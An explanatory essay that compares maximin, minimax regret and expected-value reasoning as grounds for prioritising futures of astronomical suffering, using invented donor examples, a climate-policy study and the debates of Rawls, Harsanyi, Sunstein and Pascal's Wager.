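# Maximin and expected value as reasons to prioritise the worst futures

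## What are the two ways of arguing for a focus on the worst futures?

Some altruists hold that preventing the worst futures, those with extreme suffering on a vast scale, should come before making likelier futures somewhat better. They can argue for this in two ways. One is to compare actions by their worst possible results, however unlikely those are. The other is to multiply the amount of suffering in each possible future by its probability, and conclude that a few terrible futures make up much of the total. Both arguments draw on ethics, for a view of which outcomes are bad and how bad, and on decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain.

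Writers on the subject call this danger a suffering risk, or s-risk. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation devoted mainly to this problem, defines it as a risk of events that bring about suffering on a cosmically significant scale. "Significant" here means significant relative to expected future suffering, excluding any suffering we can't influence. *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site, instead requires that the suffering vastly exceed all that has existed on Earth so far. If the future already holds enormous suffering from other sources, an event could meet the second definition but not the first, because the suffering it caused would be small relative to what was already expected.

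An s-risk need not involve human extinction, or even a future that is bad overall. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of an event that creates 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10<sup>35</sup> happy ones. This counts as an s-risk even though there are ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one.

Digital labour is one concrete scenario. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (2023), DiGiovanni imagines a civilisation spread across galaxies that needs huge amounts of computation. Its rulers force astronomical numbers of digital minds to do the work, and the minds suffer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly describes trillions of artificial minds labouring in terrible conditions. This could happen without anyone wanting the suffering, if the rulers found it cheaper to permit than to prevent. DiGiovanni compares it to slavery, which societies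 permitted because they gave its victims so little moral consideration. Factory farming is a more recent precedent. The number of land animals killed for meat each year rose from at least 10 billion in 1970 to about 70 billion by 2020.

The likelihood of the digital-labour scenario depends on whether digital minds could suffer, which philosophers dispute, and on how hard it would be to design ones that suffer little or not at all, which is also unclear. If designing such minds turns out to be very easy, DiGiovanni thinks an s-risk from this cause is unlikely by default.

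### Options, states and outcomes

Decision theorists usually begin by putting a problem into a table. The rows are the options open to the chooser. The columns are the states, which are the ways the world could turn out that the chooser can't control. Exactly one state will be actual. Each cell holds the outcome of taking that option in that state. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, uses the example of roulette, where the bets are the options, the slots where the ball can land are the states, and a win or a loss is the outcome.

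The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If V(A, s) is the value of the outcome of option A in state s, and P(s) is the probability of that state, then

EV(A) = Σ P(s) × V(A, s),

where the sum runs over all the states. (This simple form assumes that the choice does not affect which state is actual.) Expected suffering is the same sum with amounts of suffering in place of values, so there the aim is to make it small.

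The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Taking it is worth 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains. If the probability of rain is 0.6, taking the umbrella has an expected value of 5 and leaving it has (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 10) = 4, so the walker should take it. If the probability is only 0.1, leaving it has an expected value of 9, so the walker should leave it at home. A walker who considered only the worst outcome of each choice would compare 5 with 0 and take the umbrella whenever rain was possible, however unlikely.

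The walker has a forecast, but people choosing between very long-run projects have nothing like it. Decision theorists have long treated the two situations separately. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, trace the distinction to the economist Frank Knight in 1921 and quote its best-known form, from Luce and Raiffa in 1957. Luce and Raiffa speak of risk when each outcome has a known probability, and of uncertainty when the probabilities are "completely unknown, or not even meaningful".

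Deep uncertainty is the newer term for the second situation, in which the evidence does not support any single set of probabilities for the outcomes. It varies in severity. In a mild case, someone might be able to defend a range, say between 1 and 20 per cent, but no single figure within it. In a worse case, they can list the possible outcomes but cannot rank them by likelihood. In a still worse case, they also suspect that the list is incomplete. The policy institute RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* uses a wider definition, which also includes cases where experts do not know or cannot agree on how the system works, or on how to value the results. For arguments about the worst futures, the lack of probabilities matters most.

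### The arguments as premises

What may be called the worst-case argument runs as follows.

1. Nobody has usable probabilities for the long-run futures that our choices might lead to.
2. When probabilities are unavailable, one should judge each option by its worst possible outcome and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.
3. The worst possible outcome is a future of extreme suffering on a vast scale.
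4. So one should choose whatever makes that future least bad.

Premise 2 is the maximin rule. It closely resembles the strong Precautionary Principle in environmental policy, which Buchak (2019) discusses in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*. Under that principle, where a grave harm remains possible, the lack of scientific certainty about it is itself a reason to take strong precautions. One of the standard criticisms Buchak lists would also apply here. Every policy, including a precaution, carries some risk of harm, and a rule about one particular disaster ignores those other harms.

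The argument needs premise 1 because premise 2 covers only cases where probabilities are missing. A person could drop that restriction and favour the worst case even when the odds are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes these positions. Deciding pessimistically because one cannot assign sharp probabilities is ambiguity aversion, while giving extra attention to worse scenarios even when one can assign such probabilities is a form of risk aversion. The worst-case argument as stated relies only on ambiguity aversion.

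Maximin also requires a decision table that lists every relevant state, although, as Helgeson notes, it requires no probabilities. In the deepest sort of uncertainty, people cannot complete that list, so they cannot be sure they have found the worst case. Premise 3 is also partly a moral claim. Someone who thought human extinction worse than any future of suffering could accept premises 1 and 2 and end up with a different priority.

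The expected-suffering argument has a different shape.

1. One should reduce expected suffering as far as one can.
2. Most expected suffering lies in a small fraction of possible futures, the worst ones.
3. People today can influence how much suffering those futures contain, or how likely they are.
4. So one should concentrate on the worst futures.

Here premise 1 is the moral claim. Premise 2, which may be called tail dominance, is a factual claim about how suffering is spread over the possible futures, and it could be false. *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* (2021) makes this measurable in principle by asking whether the futures with the most suffering, up to a combined probability of 1 per cent, account for more than half of the expected total.

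For the argument to work, the influence in premise 3 has to be large enough, per unit of effort, to compete with what the same effort would do elsewhere. The same 2021 essay raises the possibility that some futures contain so much suffering because suffering in them is hard to prevent. In that case premise 2 could be true and the conclusion still wrong, since a year of work would achieve more in some less terrible future where suffering is easier to prevent. DiGiovanni includes part of this requirement in the claim itself, which says that large fractions of expected future suffering must come from a fairly small set of factors over which present generations have some influence.

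The two arguments are in tension. Premise 2 of the expected-suffering argument is a claim about probabilities, and anyone who accepts premise 1 of the worst-case argument has given up the means to support it. An altruist who says that the far future is unknowable, but also that most expected suffering lies in the worst 1 per cent of possible futures, needs to explain how both can be true. A middle position is possible, since someone might have rough ranges of probability that are good enough for some comparisons and useless for others. But the two arguments can't simply be added together as independent support for focusing on the worst futures.

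### Three futures and two programmes

The arguments can be tested on the same invented numbers. Suppose there are three possible futures: Ordinary, with 10 units of suffering; Bad, with 1,000; and Worst, with 1,000,000. A donor can pay for one of two programmes that cost the same.

| | Ordinary future | Bad future | Worst future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.9 | 0.1 − *p* | *p* |
| Suffering with no programme | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
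| Suffering with the Targeted programme | 10 | 1,000 | 900,000 |
| Suffering with the Broad programme | 8 | 800 | 1,000,000 |

The Ordinary future has a fixed probability of 0.9. The Worst future has probability *p*, which is above zero and below 0.1, and the Bad future has the remaining 0.1 − *p*. The Targeted programme reduces suffering by a tenth in the Worst future only. The Broad programme reduces suffering by a fifth in the Ordinary and Bad futures only.

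The programmes are named after DiGiovanni's distinction between targeted and broad work. Targeted work aims to block specific pathways to an s-risk, for instance by researching why powerful AI systems might fall into destructive conflict with one another. Broad work, such as building more stable political institutions, affects many pathways at once. The example exaggerates the difference, because DiGiovanni expects broad work to do some good in the worst futures too.

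It also makes a less obvious simplification, which is that each programme changes how much suffering a future contains but not how likely that future is. Much real work on s-risks is meant to make the worst futures less likely. This difference hardly matters when calculating expected suffering, because cutting the Worst future's suffering by a tenth reduces expected suffering by almost exactly as much as cutting its probability by a tenth and letting the Ordinary future happen instead. Under maximin, however, a programme that only made the Worst future less likely would count as no improvement, because the worst possible outcome would still be 1,000,000 units of suffering.

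Two hypothetical donors, Ruth and Omar, both pay for the Targeted programme. Ruth accepts the worst-case argument and assumes only that the Worst future is possible. Omar accepts the expected-suffering argument and assumes that *p* is about one in a thousand. As long as nothing changes, their donations look the same.

Suppose the Worst future is the digital-labour scenario, and engineers report that designing digital workers who do not suffer looks far cheaper than anyone had thought. Omar now puts *p* at one in a million. The Worst future's contribution to his sum has fallen by a factor of a thousand while the rest has barely changed, so he has to recalculate and may well switch to the Broad programme. Ruth doesn't have to recalculate, because she never used *p* in her reasoning and the scenario is still possible and still the worst on the list.

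Her position is harder to defend if the news replaces guesses with a well-supported probability. She then has a usable figure for *p*, so premise 1 of her argument is false. She can either do the same calculation as Omar or argue that the worst case deserves priority even when its probability is known and tiny. That claim is stronger than her original one and needs its own defence.

The donors would also disagree about what is worth finding out. Omar has reason to pay for research that narrows down *p*, since a better estimate could change where he gives all his money. Such research is useful to Ruth if it could show that the Worst future is impossible or reveal a worse one.

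A small *p* doesn't settle the matter for Omar either, because he multiplies the probability by the amount of suffering. If the Worst future held a billion units of suffering instead of a million, a probability of one in a million would give it the same weight he first gave it. People disagree about how far to follow this kind of multiplication towards ever smaller probabilities of ever larger harms. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes to such extreme risks and rules out only the most sweeping positions on either side.

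## How do maximin and minimax regret choose without probabilities?

Ruth, the donor who reasons from the worst case, chose the Targeted programme without using *p*. She could do so because the formula for maximin contains no probabilities. If V(A, s) is again the value of option A in state s, the rule says to

choose the option A with the highest min V(A, s),

where min V(A, s) is the lowest value that A has in any possible state. In the three-futures example suffering is all that counts, so a programme's lowest value is the largest amount of suffering it could leave.

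In a 1950 book, the statistician Abraham Wald set out a general theory of statistical decisions based on this rule. The economist Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, recalls that maximin and its variants were the prevailing approach to choice under uncertainty from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s. After that, most decision theorists came to prefer maximising expected value with subjective probabilities, which are a person's own degrees of belief. Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951 as a modification of Wald's rule, but his 1954 book became a standard defence of subjective probability.

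### Maximin in the three futures

The Targeted programme would leave at most 900,000 units of suffering, while the Broad programme could leave 1,000,000. Ruth therefore chooses Targeted, whether *p* is 9 per cent or one in a trillion.

Her choice changes only if *p* is exactly zero. The Worst future is then impossible, so its column drops out of the table. The worst remaining case is the Bad future, with 1,000 units under Targeted and 800 under Broad, so she switches to Broad. Maximin is therefore probability-blind, meaning that changing the probabilities doesn't change the option it selects, as long as none of them becomes zero.

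Maximin also rates the Broad programme no higher than doing nothing, because the worst outcome is 1,000,000 units either way. Yet Broad reduces suffering in two futures and does no harm in the third. The usual fix is to break ties by comparing the next-worst outcomes. Broad then beats doing nothing (800 against 1,000) but still ranks below Targeted.

In return, maximin needs only a ranking of outcomes from best to worst, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* points out. Ruth doesn't have to know that the Worst future holds a thousand times as much suffering as the Bad one. This helps anyone who doubts that we could put numbers on the suffering of digital minds. But it also means that the sizes of the differences between outcomes don't affect her decision. Savage used minimax regret to take those sizes into account.

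### Minimax regret

The regret of an option in a state is the gap between the best value available in that state and the value of the option:

R(A, s) = max V(B, s) − V(A, s),

where the maximum runs over all the options B on offer. Minimax regret says to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. In the example, Targeted does 2 units worse than Broad in the Ordinary future and 200 units worse in the Bad future. Broad does 100,000 units worse than Targeted in the Worst future.

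| Regret | Ordinary future | Bad future | Worst future | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 2 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Broad | 0 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

A donor who follows this rule also chooses Targeted. The rule also ignores probabilities, except that the donor again chooses Broad when *p* is exactly zero.

The two rules can choose differently if the Targeted programme is much weaker. Suppose it lowers suffering in the Worst future by only 100 units, to 999,900. Ruth still chooses it, since 999,900 is less than 1,000,000, and she would do so even if it prevented only a single unit. The donor who uses minimax regret pays for the Broad programme instead, because Broad's largest regret is now 100, in the Worst future, while Targeted's is still 200, in the Bad future. This donor chooses Broad whenever Targeted reduces suffering in the Worst future by less than 200 units, or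 0.02 per cent.

The encyclopedia takes another example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which the same two rules give different answers about whether to treat a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, or it might make no difference because the lake will recover or die anyway. The chemical harms animals that drink the water, which counts as −5, and the death of the lake counts as −12. The worst result of treating the lake is −17, a dead lake and sick animals, and the worst result of leaving it alone is −12, so the maximin choice is to leave it alone. The largest regret from treating it is 5, when the treatment achieves nothing, and the largest regret from leaving it alone is 7, when the treatment would have worked, so the minimax regret choice is to treat it.

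Hansson thinks maximin gives the properly cautious answer in this example, because caution means avoiding the worst case. Chisholm and Clarke, who defend minimax regret, think a sensible rule of precaution should also give some weight to the benefits it gives up. The example is awkward for using maximin to guide work on terrible futures, because an intervention that usually helps, but has a side effect and might fail, can make the worst case slightly worse. Maximin then rules it out, however much good it would do in every other case.

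### How adding an option can reverse the ranking

Under minimax regret, a new option can reverse the ranking of two old ones even if nobody would choose the new option, because regret depends on what else the chooser could have done. For example, we could add a Drastic programme to the case with the weak Targeted programme. The Drastic programme lowers suffering in the Worst future by 300 units but raises it by 200 in the Bad future.

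| Suffering | Ordinary future | Bad future | Worst future | Largest regret without Drastic | Largest regret with Drastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted (weak) | 10 | 1,000 | 999,900 | 200 | 200 |
| Broad | 8 | 800 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 300 |
| Drastic | 10 | 1,200 | 999,700 | – | 400 |

Without the Drastic programme, the donor chooses Broad. Adding it raises Broad's largest regret to 300, because the donor could now have prevented 300 units in the Worst future. Targeted's largest regret stays at 200, so the donor switches to Targeted, even though the Drastic programme itself ranks last.

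A defender of minimax regret could answer that how badly someone has chosen does depend on what they passed up. That is reasonable when the list of options is complete. But altruists often draw up their list quickly, and it seems wrong for their choice between two programmes to depend on whether somebody remembered to include a bad third one. Maximin doesn't have this problem. If the Drastic programme were on the list, Ruth would choose it, but she would still rank the other two the same way.

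### A real use: choosing a climate policy

The economists DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy With Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, used minimax regret to choose a path for cutting carbon emissions. They treated as unknown both how strongly the climate responds to carbon and the discount rate, which is the yearly rate at which an economic calculation shrinks future costs. The discount rate matters a great deal over long periods. At 1 per cent, damage of $1,000 a century from now counts as about $370 today, and at 7 per cent it counts as about $1.

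Economists disagree about the right discount rate partly because they disagree about future growth and partly because they disagree about ethics, in particular how much weight to give later generations. DeCanio and colleagues included both kinds of disagreement in their list of states by combining six climate models with seven discount rates, from 1 to 7 per cent, to get 42 possible states. For each state, they calculated the policy that would minimise the combined cost of emissions cuts and climate damage. They added a policy of no cuts, then calculated the regret of all 43 policies in every state.

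With middle values for the costs of cuts and of damage, the policy with the smallest maximum regret was the one designed for a 2 per cent discount rate and one of the more sensitive climate models. Its largest regret was about 0.27 per cent of the present value of future world output, against 44 per cent for making no cuts. If the right rate is 1 per cent and the most sensitive climate model is correct, the policy cuts too little, and its regret is 0.273 per cent. If the right rate is 4 per cent and the least sensitive model is correct, it cuts too much, and its regret is 0.270 per cent. Minimax regret tends to balance the two regrets in this way, because moving the policy far in either direction would increase one of them.

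The three economists repeated the exercise for nine combinations of abatement costs and damage costs. The 2 per cent rate was chosen every time, and the chosen policy kept peak warming below 2°C in all but two cases, both with the highest abatement costs.

Maximin would have led to a stricter policy. In this model, costs are highest when the discount rate is 1 per cent and the climate is most sensitive, so a planner using maximin would adopt the best policy for that state and ignore the other 41. With the middle cost values, that policy's largest regret is 0.526, almost twice that of the policy chosen by minimax regret.

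The study mostly avoids the problem of added options, because it measures regret against the best of all feasible paths in each state, not just the best of the 43 policies. Adding a 44th policy could not raise the regret of the others. But the result still depends on which states are listed. Policies designed for high discount rates do badly because the list includes a rate of 1 per cent, and an economist who thought that rate indefensible would have reason to recommend weaker cuts. Minimax regret does not require anyone to say how likely the 1 per cent rate is to be right, but someone still has to decide whether to include it. Climate economists can draw their list from published models and rates. Someone who wants to prevent suffering in the far future has no comparable set of models, and no way to calculate the best available response to each possible future.

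### When may a chooser ignore probabilities?

The best-known defence of maximin comes from the philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagines people choosing the basic institutions of their society without knowing what their own place in it will be, and argues that they should look to the worst place they might end up in. He does not recommend this as a general way to make decisions. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes the three features that, for Rawls, make the rule plausible:

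- The chooser has no probabilities for the outcomes, or only very insecure ones.
- The chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have outcomes that one can hardly accept.

Rawls thought the case for maximin was clearest when all three features were fully present, and otherwise called it "a maxim, a rule of thumb".

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these features into a restricted precautionary principle, which says to take precautions against the worst case when all three are present. In his example, which Sunstein reproduces, you either receive $100 or are shot if you choose A, and either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist if you choose B. With no idea of the odds, most people would think it foolish to choose A for another $50. Gardiner thinks climate change has the same three features, because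 nobody has reliable probabilities for the damage it will do, that damage could be catastrophic, and the world economy can manage the expense of stabilising emissions.

Sunstein disputes the last of these claims. Eliminating the worst climate scenarios would require heavy spending now, which he expects to raise energy prices and increase poverty. People care about such losses. If they didn't, the principle would be nearly trivial, since everyone would pay a dollar to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe. Gardiner also claims that the principle matches ordinary judgement, but *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation match it better.

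Gardiner adds a requirement that the outcomes be realistic. Without it, any disaster someone could imagine would call for precautions. Hopster notes that other philosophers impose the same restriction under other names, such as Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement". But as Sunstein remarks, anyone who can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic can assign some probabilities after all. In the three-futures example, the requirement means that Ruth would switch to the Broad programme at whatever small value of *p* she thought too low to take seriously, rather than at zero.

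One way round this is to judge plausibility by scientific argument instead of probability. The encyclopedia describes a version by David Resnik, who asks whether a threat is coherent, has precedents and fits what we know. On this view a threat can be plausible even if we think it almost impossible. Ruth would then not need to name a threshold for *p*, but she might have to keep paying for the Targeted programme because of a future she was almost sure would never happen.

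### Do the conditions hold for far-future suffering?

The lack of probabilities is the easiest condition to meet. Sunstein asks how likely it is that at least a hundred million human beings will be alive in 10,000 years, and thinks most people can say little more than that the probability is between 0 and 100 per cent. The likelihood of the digital-labour scenario is even harder to estimate, because it depends on a similar forecast and also on whether digital minds can suffer. But Sunstein thinks such complete uncertainty is rare in practice. If an altruist could defend even a rough upper limit on *p*, the case for maximin would weaken, and they could use rules that work with a range of probabilities.

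Caring little about further gains is much harder for an altruist. In Rawls's argument, the chooser gives up extra benefits for herself, and she may well feel she already has enough. By paying for the Targeted programme, Ruth gives up a one-fifth reduction in the suffering of everyone in the Ordinary and Bad futures, and it would be strange for someone moved by suffering to care very little about that.

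She could say that some outcomes are so bad that no gain elsewhere makes up for them, which is how the economist Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition. But the 1,000 units in the Bad future may be equally extreme suffering with fewer victims. She would then be weighing more of the same kind of suffering against less of it, and Aldred's interpretation would not apply.

The condition about unacceptable outcomes fails less obviously. The encyclopedia takes Rawls's condition to require that the guaranteed minimum be acceptable. The programme that Ruth rejects could leave a million units of suffering, a dreadful outcome, but the Targeted programme, which she chooses, could still leave 900,000. In Gardiner's example, choosing B guarantees that nobody will shoot you, whereas the Targeted programme gives no such assurance.

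A programme that made the Worst future no worse than the Bad one would fit the argument much better. By choosing it over Broad, Ruth would give up at most 200 units of improvement to reduce the largest possible amount of suffering from 1,000,000 to 1,000. An altruist might still find 1,000 units unacceptable, but this is the sort of case Rawls and Gardiner had in mind. Such a programme would have to be far more powerful than one that reduces suffering in the worst outcome by a tenth.

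The digital-labour scenario has rough precedents in slavery and factory farming, so it would probably pass Resnik's realism test if digital minds can suffer. The test could rule out some more exotic futures, and people who disagreed about where to draw the line would disagree about what to fund.

### Harsanyi's objection

Harsanyi, who thought Rawls was wrong to choose maximin, imagines someone in New York with two job offers. One is a dull, badly paid job in the city. The other is an excellent job in Chicago, but taking it means catching a plane, which might crash. Since the worst outcome of going is death and the worst outcome of staying is a poor job, maximin requires this person to stay, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job is. Maximin would also rule out crossing a street or driving over a bridge, because either could be fatal.

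Harsanyi says the underlying fault is a lack of continuity. He argues that it is irrational to let a very unlikely event govern everything you do, however small its probability. Ruth's decision has the same feature, since it would change only if *p* were exactly zero.

The best reply is that Rawls's conditions exclude the job example. We have good statistics on plane crashes, and the traveller cares a lot about the better job, so someone who accepts maximin only under those conditions can take the flight. Restricting maximin this way avoids absurd results in daily life, but Ruth must then rely on conditions that her own case only partly meets.

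Harsanyi also objected to the maximin view of justice, which puts the worst-off person first. He imagined two patients with pneumonia, one otherwise healthy and the other dying of cancer, and only enough antibiotic for one. Under the maximin view, the drug goes to the cancer patient, whom it can help much less. Rawls replied in print that maximin was a principle for the large-scale design of institutions, not for cases like this. Harsanyi thought this a poor defence, because one can restate the example as a national policy affecting several hundred thousand patients.

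That exchange doesn't help Ruth much, even though her problem is on the largest scale, because she needs a defence of the maximin rule for uncertain choices. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, calls that rule and the maximin principle of fairness "two very different things", and gives reasons only for the principle of fairness.

Harsanyi also argues that nobody can really avoid probabilities, even when none are given. If someone is offered either a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election or one that pays $100 if the candidate loses, their choice shows whether they think the candidate's chances are at least even or at most even. In the same way, he says, people who follow maximin act as though the worst outcome were certain or nearly so, whether or not they think about probabilities.

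Under maximin, Ruth would choose the Targeted programme even if it prevented just one unit of suffering in the Worst future and she had no probabilities at all, not even the 0.9 for the Ordinary future. To make the same choice by minimising expected suffering, she would have to think the Worst future more than twice as likely as the Ordinary one and more than 200 times as likely as the Bad one.

Sunstein answers that choices reveal how people bet, not what the evidence supports. His two Labradors' reactions to cars and strange noises also imply probabilities of a sort, but it doesn't follow that the dogs never face real uncertainty. This seems right, and it means Ruth can consistently deny that she thinks the Worst future is 200 times as likely as the Bad one.

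Someone who follows maximin need not believe that the worst future is almost certain, but she still has to explain why she acts as if she did. Sunstein himself rejects the old rule that people with no information should treat all outcomes as equally likely, because that assumption is no better than any other. If he is right, ignorance also gives her no obvious reason to put nearly all the weight on one future.

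### Sunstein's qualified defence

Economists have often said that maximin makes sense only for someone with infinite risk aversion. Sunstein thinks this misses the point, because the rule is for cases where the probabilities are unknown. His own doubts are about what people lose by guarding against the worst case. He thinks they should weigh that loss against how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes.

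Suppose one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, and another has a best of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin favours the first because its worst outcome is better. That is a bad choice if the step from −5 to −6 is a minor annoyance and the step from 10 to 15 matters a lot, but it may be a good one if the step from −5 to −6 is the difference between life and death.

Sunstein also describes a society that faces perhaps a thousand hazards, each potentially catastrophic and of unknown probability. It faces as many lesser hazards, some of them extremely bad and 90 per cent likely. Under maximin it would spend heavily to eliminate the potential catastrophes, and removing even one might leave no money to prevent the highly likely harms. An altruist with a small budget and a long list of terrible futures is in much the same position.

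Ruth could reply that the answers to Sunstein's questions favour her programme. It prevents 100,000 units of suffering in the Worst future and gives up at most 200 in any other. This is a good reply, and if the Targeted programme is as strong as in the original table, it may be the best defence of her choice that doesn't use *p*. The weak version, which prevents 100 units and gives up as many as 200, would fail the same test.

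However, her reply compares the sizes of gains and losses, which minimax regret does but maximin does not. To make this comparison, she needs to know the amount of suffering in each future, not just how the futures rank from best to worst. If she would fund the Broad programme whenever the comparison favours it, she is no longer following maximin.

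## Do these rules single out futures of extreme suffering?

Under maximin, Ruth should guard against the worst case, but she has to decide which case that is. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that, for people worried about human extinction, following maximin would mean we should all start "partying as if there were no tomorrow".

We can't remove the risk of extinction entirely. Even if we dealt with every danger on Earth, a change in the vacuum of space that began long ago in a distant galaxy could arrive without warning and destroy us. If extinction, which is therefore a possible result of anything we do, is also the worst possible result, maximin compares our options by how well they would turn out if extinction were about to happen. It would then favour spending money on a party over saving it for old age or spending it on long-term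 research, since the savings and research would be wasted. Bostrom found this implausible and preferred to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, which covers extinction and any other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

The argument assumes that nothing is worse than extinction. Ruth thinks a future of vast suffering would be worse, so under maximin she would compare options by their outcomes in that future. The Targeted programme would prevent 100,000 units of suffering there, which no party could match.

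Her reply depends on having a programme like that to fund. If nothing could make the Worst future less bad, her options would differ in that future only in their near-term effects. Curing one person's headache today would bring the total in the worst case slightly below 1,000,000 units, so maximin would prefer it to any long-term project that left the Worst future as bad as before. For anyone who also counted pleasure, maximin would again recommend partying, as Bostrom described.

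### A programme that only changes the odds

Suppose the Worst future has a probability of 1 per cent, and a new Prevention programme would cut this to 0.001 per cent. The programme would not make the Worst future less bad if it still happened. If the programme succeeds, the Ordinary future happens instead.

With no programme, expected suffering is (0.9 × 10) + (0.09 × 1,000) + (0.01 × 1,000,000) = 10,099 units. The Prevention programme reduces it by about 9,990 units, to about 109. At the same odds, the Targeted programme reduces expected suffering by 1,000 units.

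Maximin doesn't count this in the Prevention programme's favour, since the worst case is unchanged. Breaking ties by the next-worst outcome doesn't help, because the programme has the same possible outcomes as doing nothing. Ruth would rather fund a programme that prevented one unit of suffering in the Worst future, even though this would lower expected suffering by only 0.01.

She would change her mind only if the programme also removed the last 0.001 per cent. That step lowers expected suffering by just 10 units, but under maximin it is the only step that matters, because it makes the Worst future impossible.

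*The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) distinguishes several kinds of precaution: giving up a risky activity, making the harm less likely, reducing the amount of harm, and arranging in advance to repair the damage. Maximin gives a reason to reduce or repair harm if this still helps in the worst case, and to give up an activity if that makes the worst case impossible. It gives no reason to make the harm merely less likely, which is the aim of much s-risk work, such as research on conflict between AI systems. An altruist who funds that research therefore needs a reason other than maximin.

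### Does minimax regret do better?

The states in a regret table can't depend on the donor's choice, so here they have to describe what the Prevention programme would do if funded. If we leave out the Bad future for simplicity, there are four possibilities.

| Suffering | No danger either way | Programme works | Programme fails | Programme backfires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 |
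| Prevention | 10 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

If we ignore the last column, minimax regret gives the sensible answer, which is to fund the programme. Doing nothing has a regret of 999,990 in the state where the programme would have worked, while funding it has no regret in any state. So minimax regret can give a reason to fund a programme that only lowers a probability, which maximin can't.

In the last column, the programme causes the Worst future when it would not otherwise have happened. This is plausible, because research into how digital minds suffer could help engineers avoid causing that suffering but could also teach a cruel person how to cause it. With this state included, funding the programme also has a largest regret of 999,990, so the rule no longer favours either option.

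If the programme also adds one unit of suffering in every state, because the money would otherwise have relieved some ordinary hardship, the largest regret of funding it is 999,991 and the largest regret of doing nothing is 999,989. This breaks the tie in the wrong direction. The donor does nothing, even though on the figures given the programme is at least a thousand times as likely to prevent the Worst future as to cause it.

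The donor could avoid this result by showing that the programme can't do as much harm as it might prevent. If the worst it could cause were the Bad future, with 1,000 units, its largest regret would be only 990 and the rule would easily favour it. This argument needs no probabilities, but it needs proof that the programme couldn't backfire on the largest scale. It is hard to see how anyone could prove that for research or political campaigns whose effects may last for centuries.

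### Pascal's Wager and the many gods

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that it is prudent to believe in God even without proof, because so much is at stake if God exists. Turner and Hartzell present this wager as a precaution: the mere possibility of eternal suffering as a punishment for unbelief is reason enough to believe. The standard reply, known as the many gods objection, is that God might instead reward people who believe only what the evidence supports and severely punish those who believe in order to stay safe. Believing would then carry the same possible penalty as not believing.

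The philosopher Neil Manson used the same objection in 2002 against what he called the catastrophe principle. As Turner and Hartzell explain it, this version of the precautionary principle calls for a remedy whenever an activity might, for all we know, have catastrophic effects. Manson pointed out that the remedy might have catastrophic effects too, so the principle condemns it on the same grounds as the activity.

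*Pascal and decision theory* (2003) gives a climate example. Suppose one plausible model shows global warming ending in human extinction unless we drastically cut fossil fuel use. Suppose another plausible model shows those cuts leading to economic collapse, then nuclear war, and then extinction in a nuclear winter. Someone who looks only at the worst case has no reason to prefer either course.

The backfiring programme is an example of the same problem. Hansson (1997) concludes in *The Limits of Precaution* that we have to apply precaution symmetrically. If so, when Ruth examines the digital-labour scenario for its worst possible result, she has to do the same for her own programme.

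Franklin dismisses this kind of objection in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*. He thinks philosophers feel free to invent gods with strange motives because the wager seems too good to be true, whereas the safety engineers of a nuclear power plant can't indulge themselves this way. Engineers do have to stop considering possibilities at some point, but they know a great deal about how reactors fail, which gives them grounds for setting some aside. Donors who want to influence the far future know much less about how their projects might fail.

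Sunstein complains that a strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including inaction. A more promising reply, reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that regulating and failing to regulate rarely carry equal risks, as historical studies of early warnings that governments ignored suggest. The philosopher Daniel Steel adds that a version of the principle must not recommend against the precaution it calls for. One can meet this requirement by raising the standard of evidence until the original danger meets it and the feared side effect of the precaution does not.

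This would help the Prevention programme if the evidence that it works were much better than the evidence that it backfires. But a donor who argues this way is comparing how well the evidence supports each possibility, which is sensible but relies on information that both maximin and minimax regret ignore.

### Is there a worst case at all?

We can always imagine a future with more suffering, because there could be more victims or they could suffer for longer. If suffering has no upper limit, there are no worst outcomes for maximin to compare. The Targeted programme doesn't change this, since reducing an unlimited range of possible suffering by a tenth still leaves it unlimited.

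Minimax regret works a little better. The regret of choosing the Broad programme would be a tenth of the suffering in the Worst future, which has no limit. The regret of choosing Targeted would still be at most 200, so the rule would select Targeted. But if Targeted could backfire and cause unlimited suffering, both options would have unlimited regret and the rule could not rank them.

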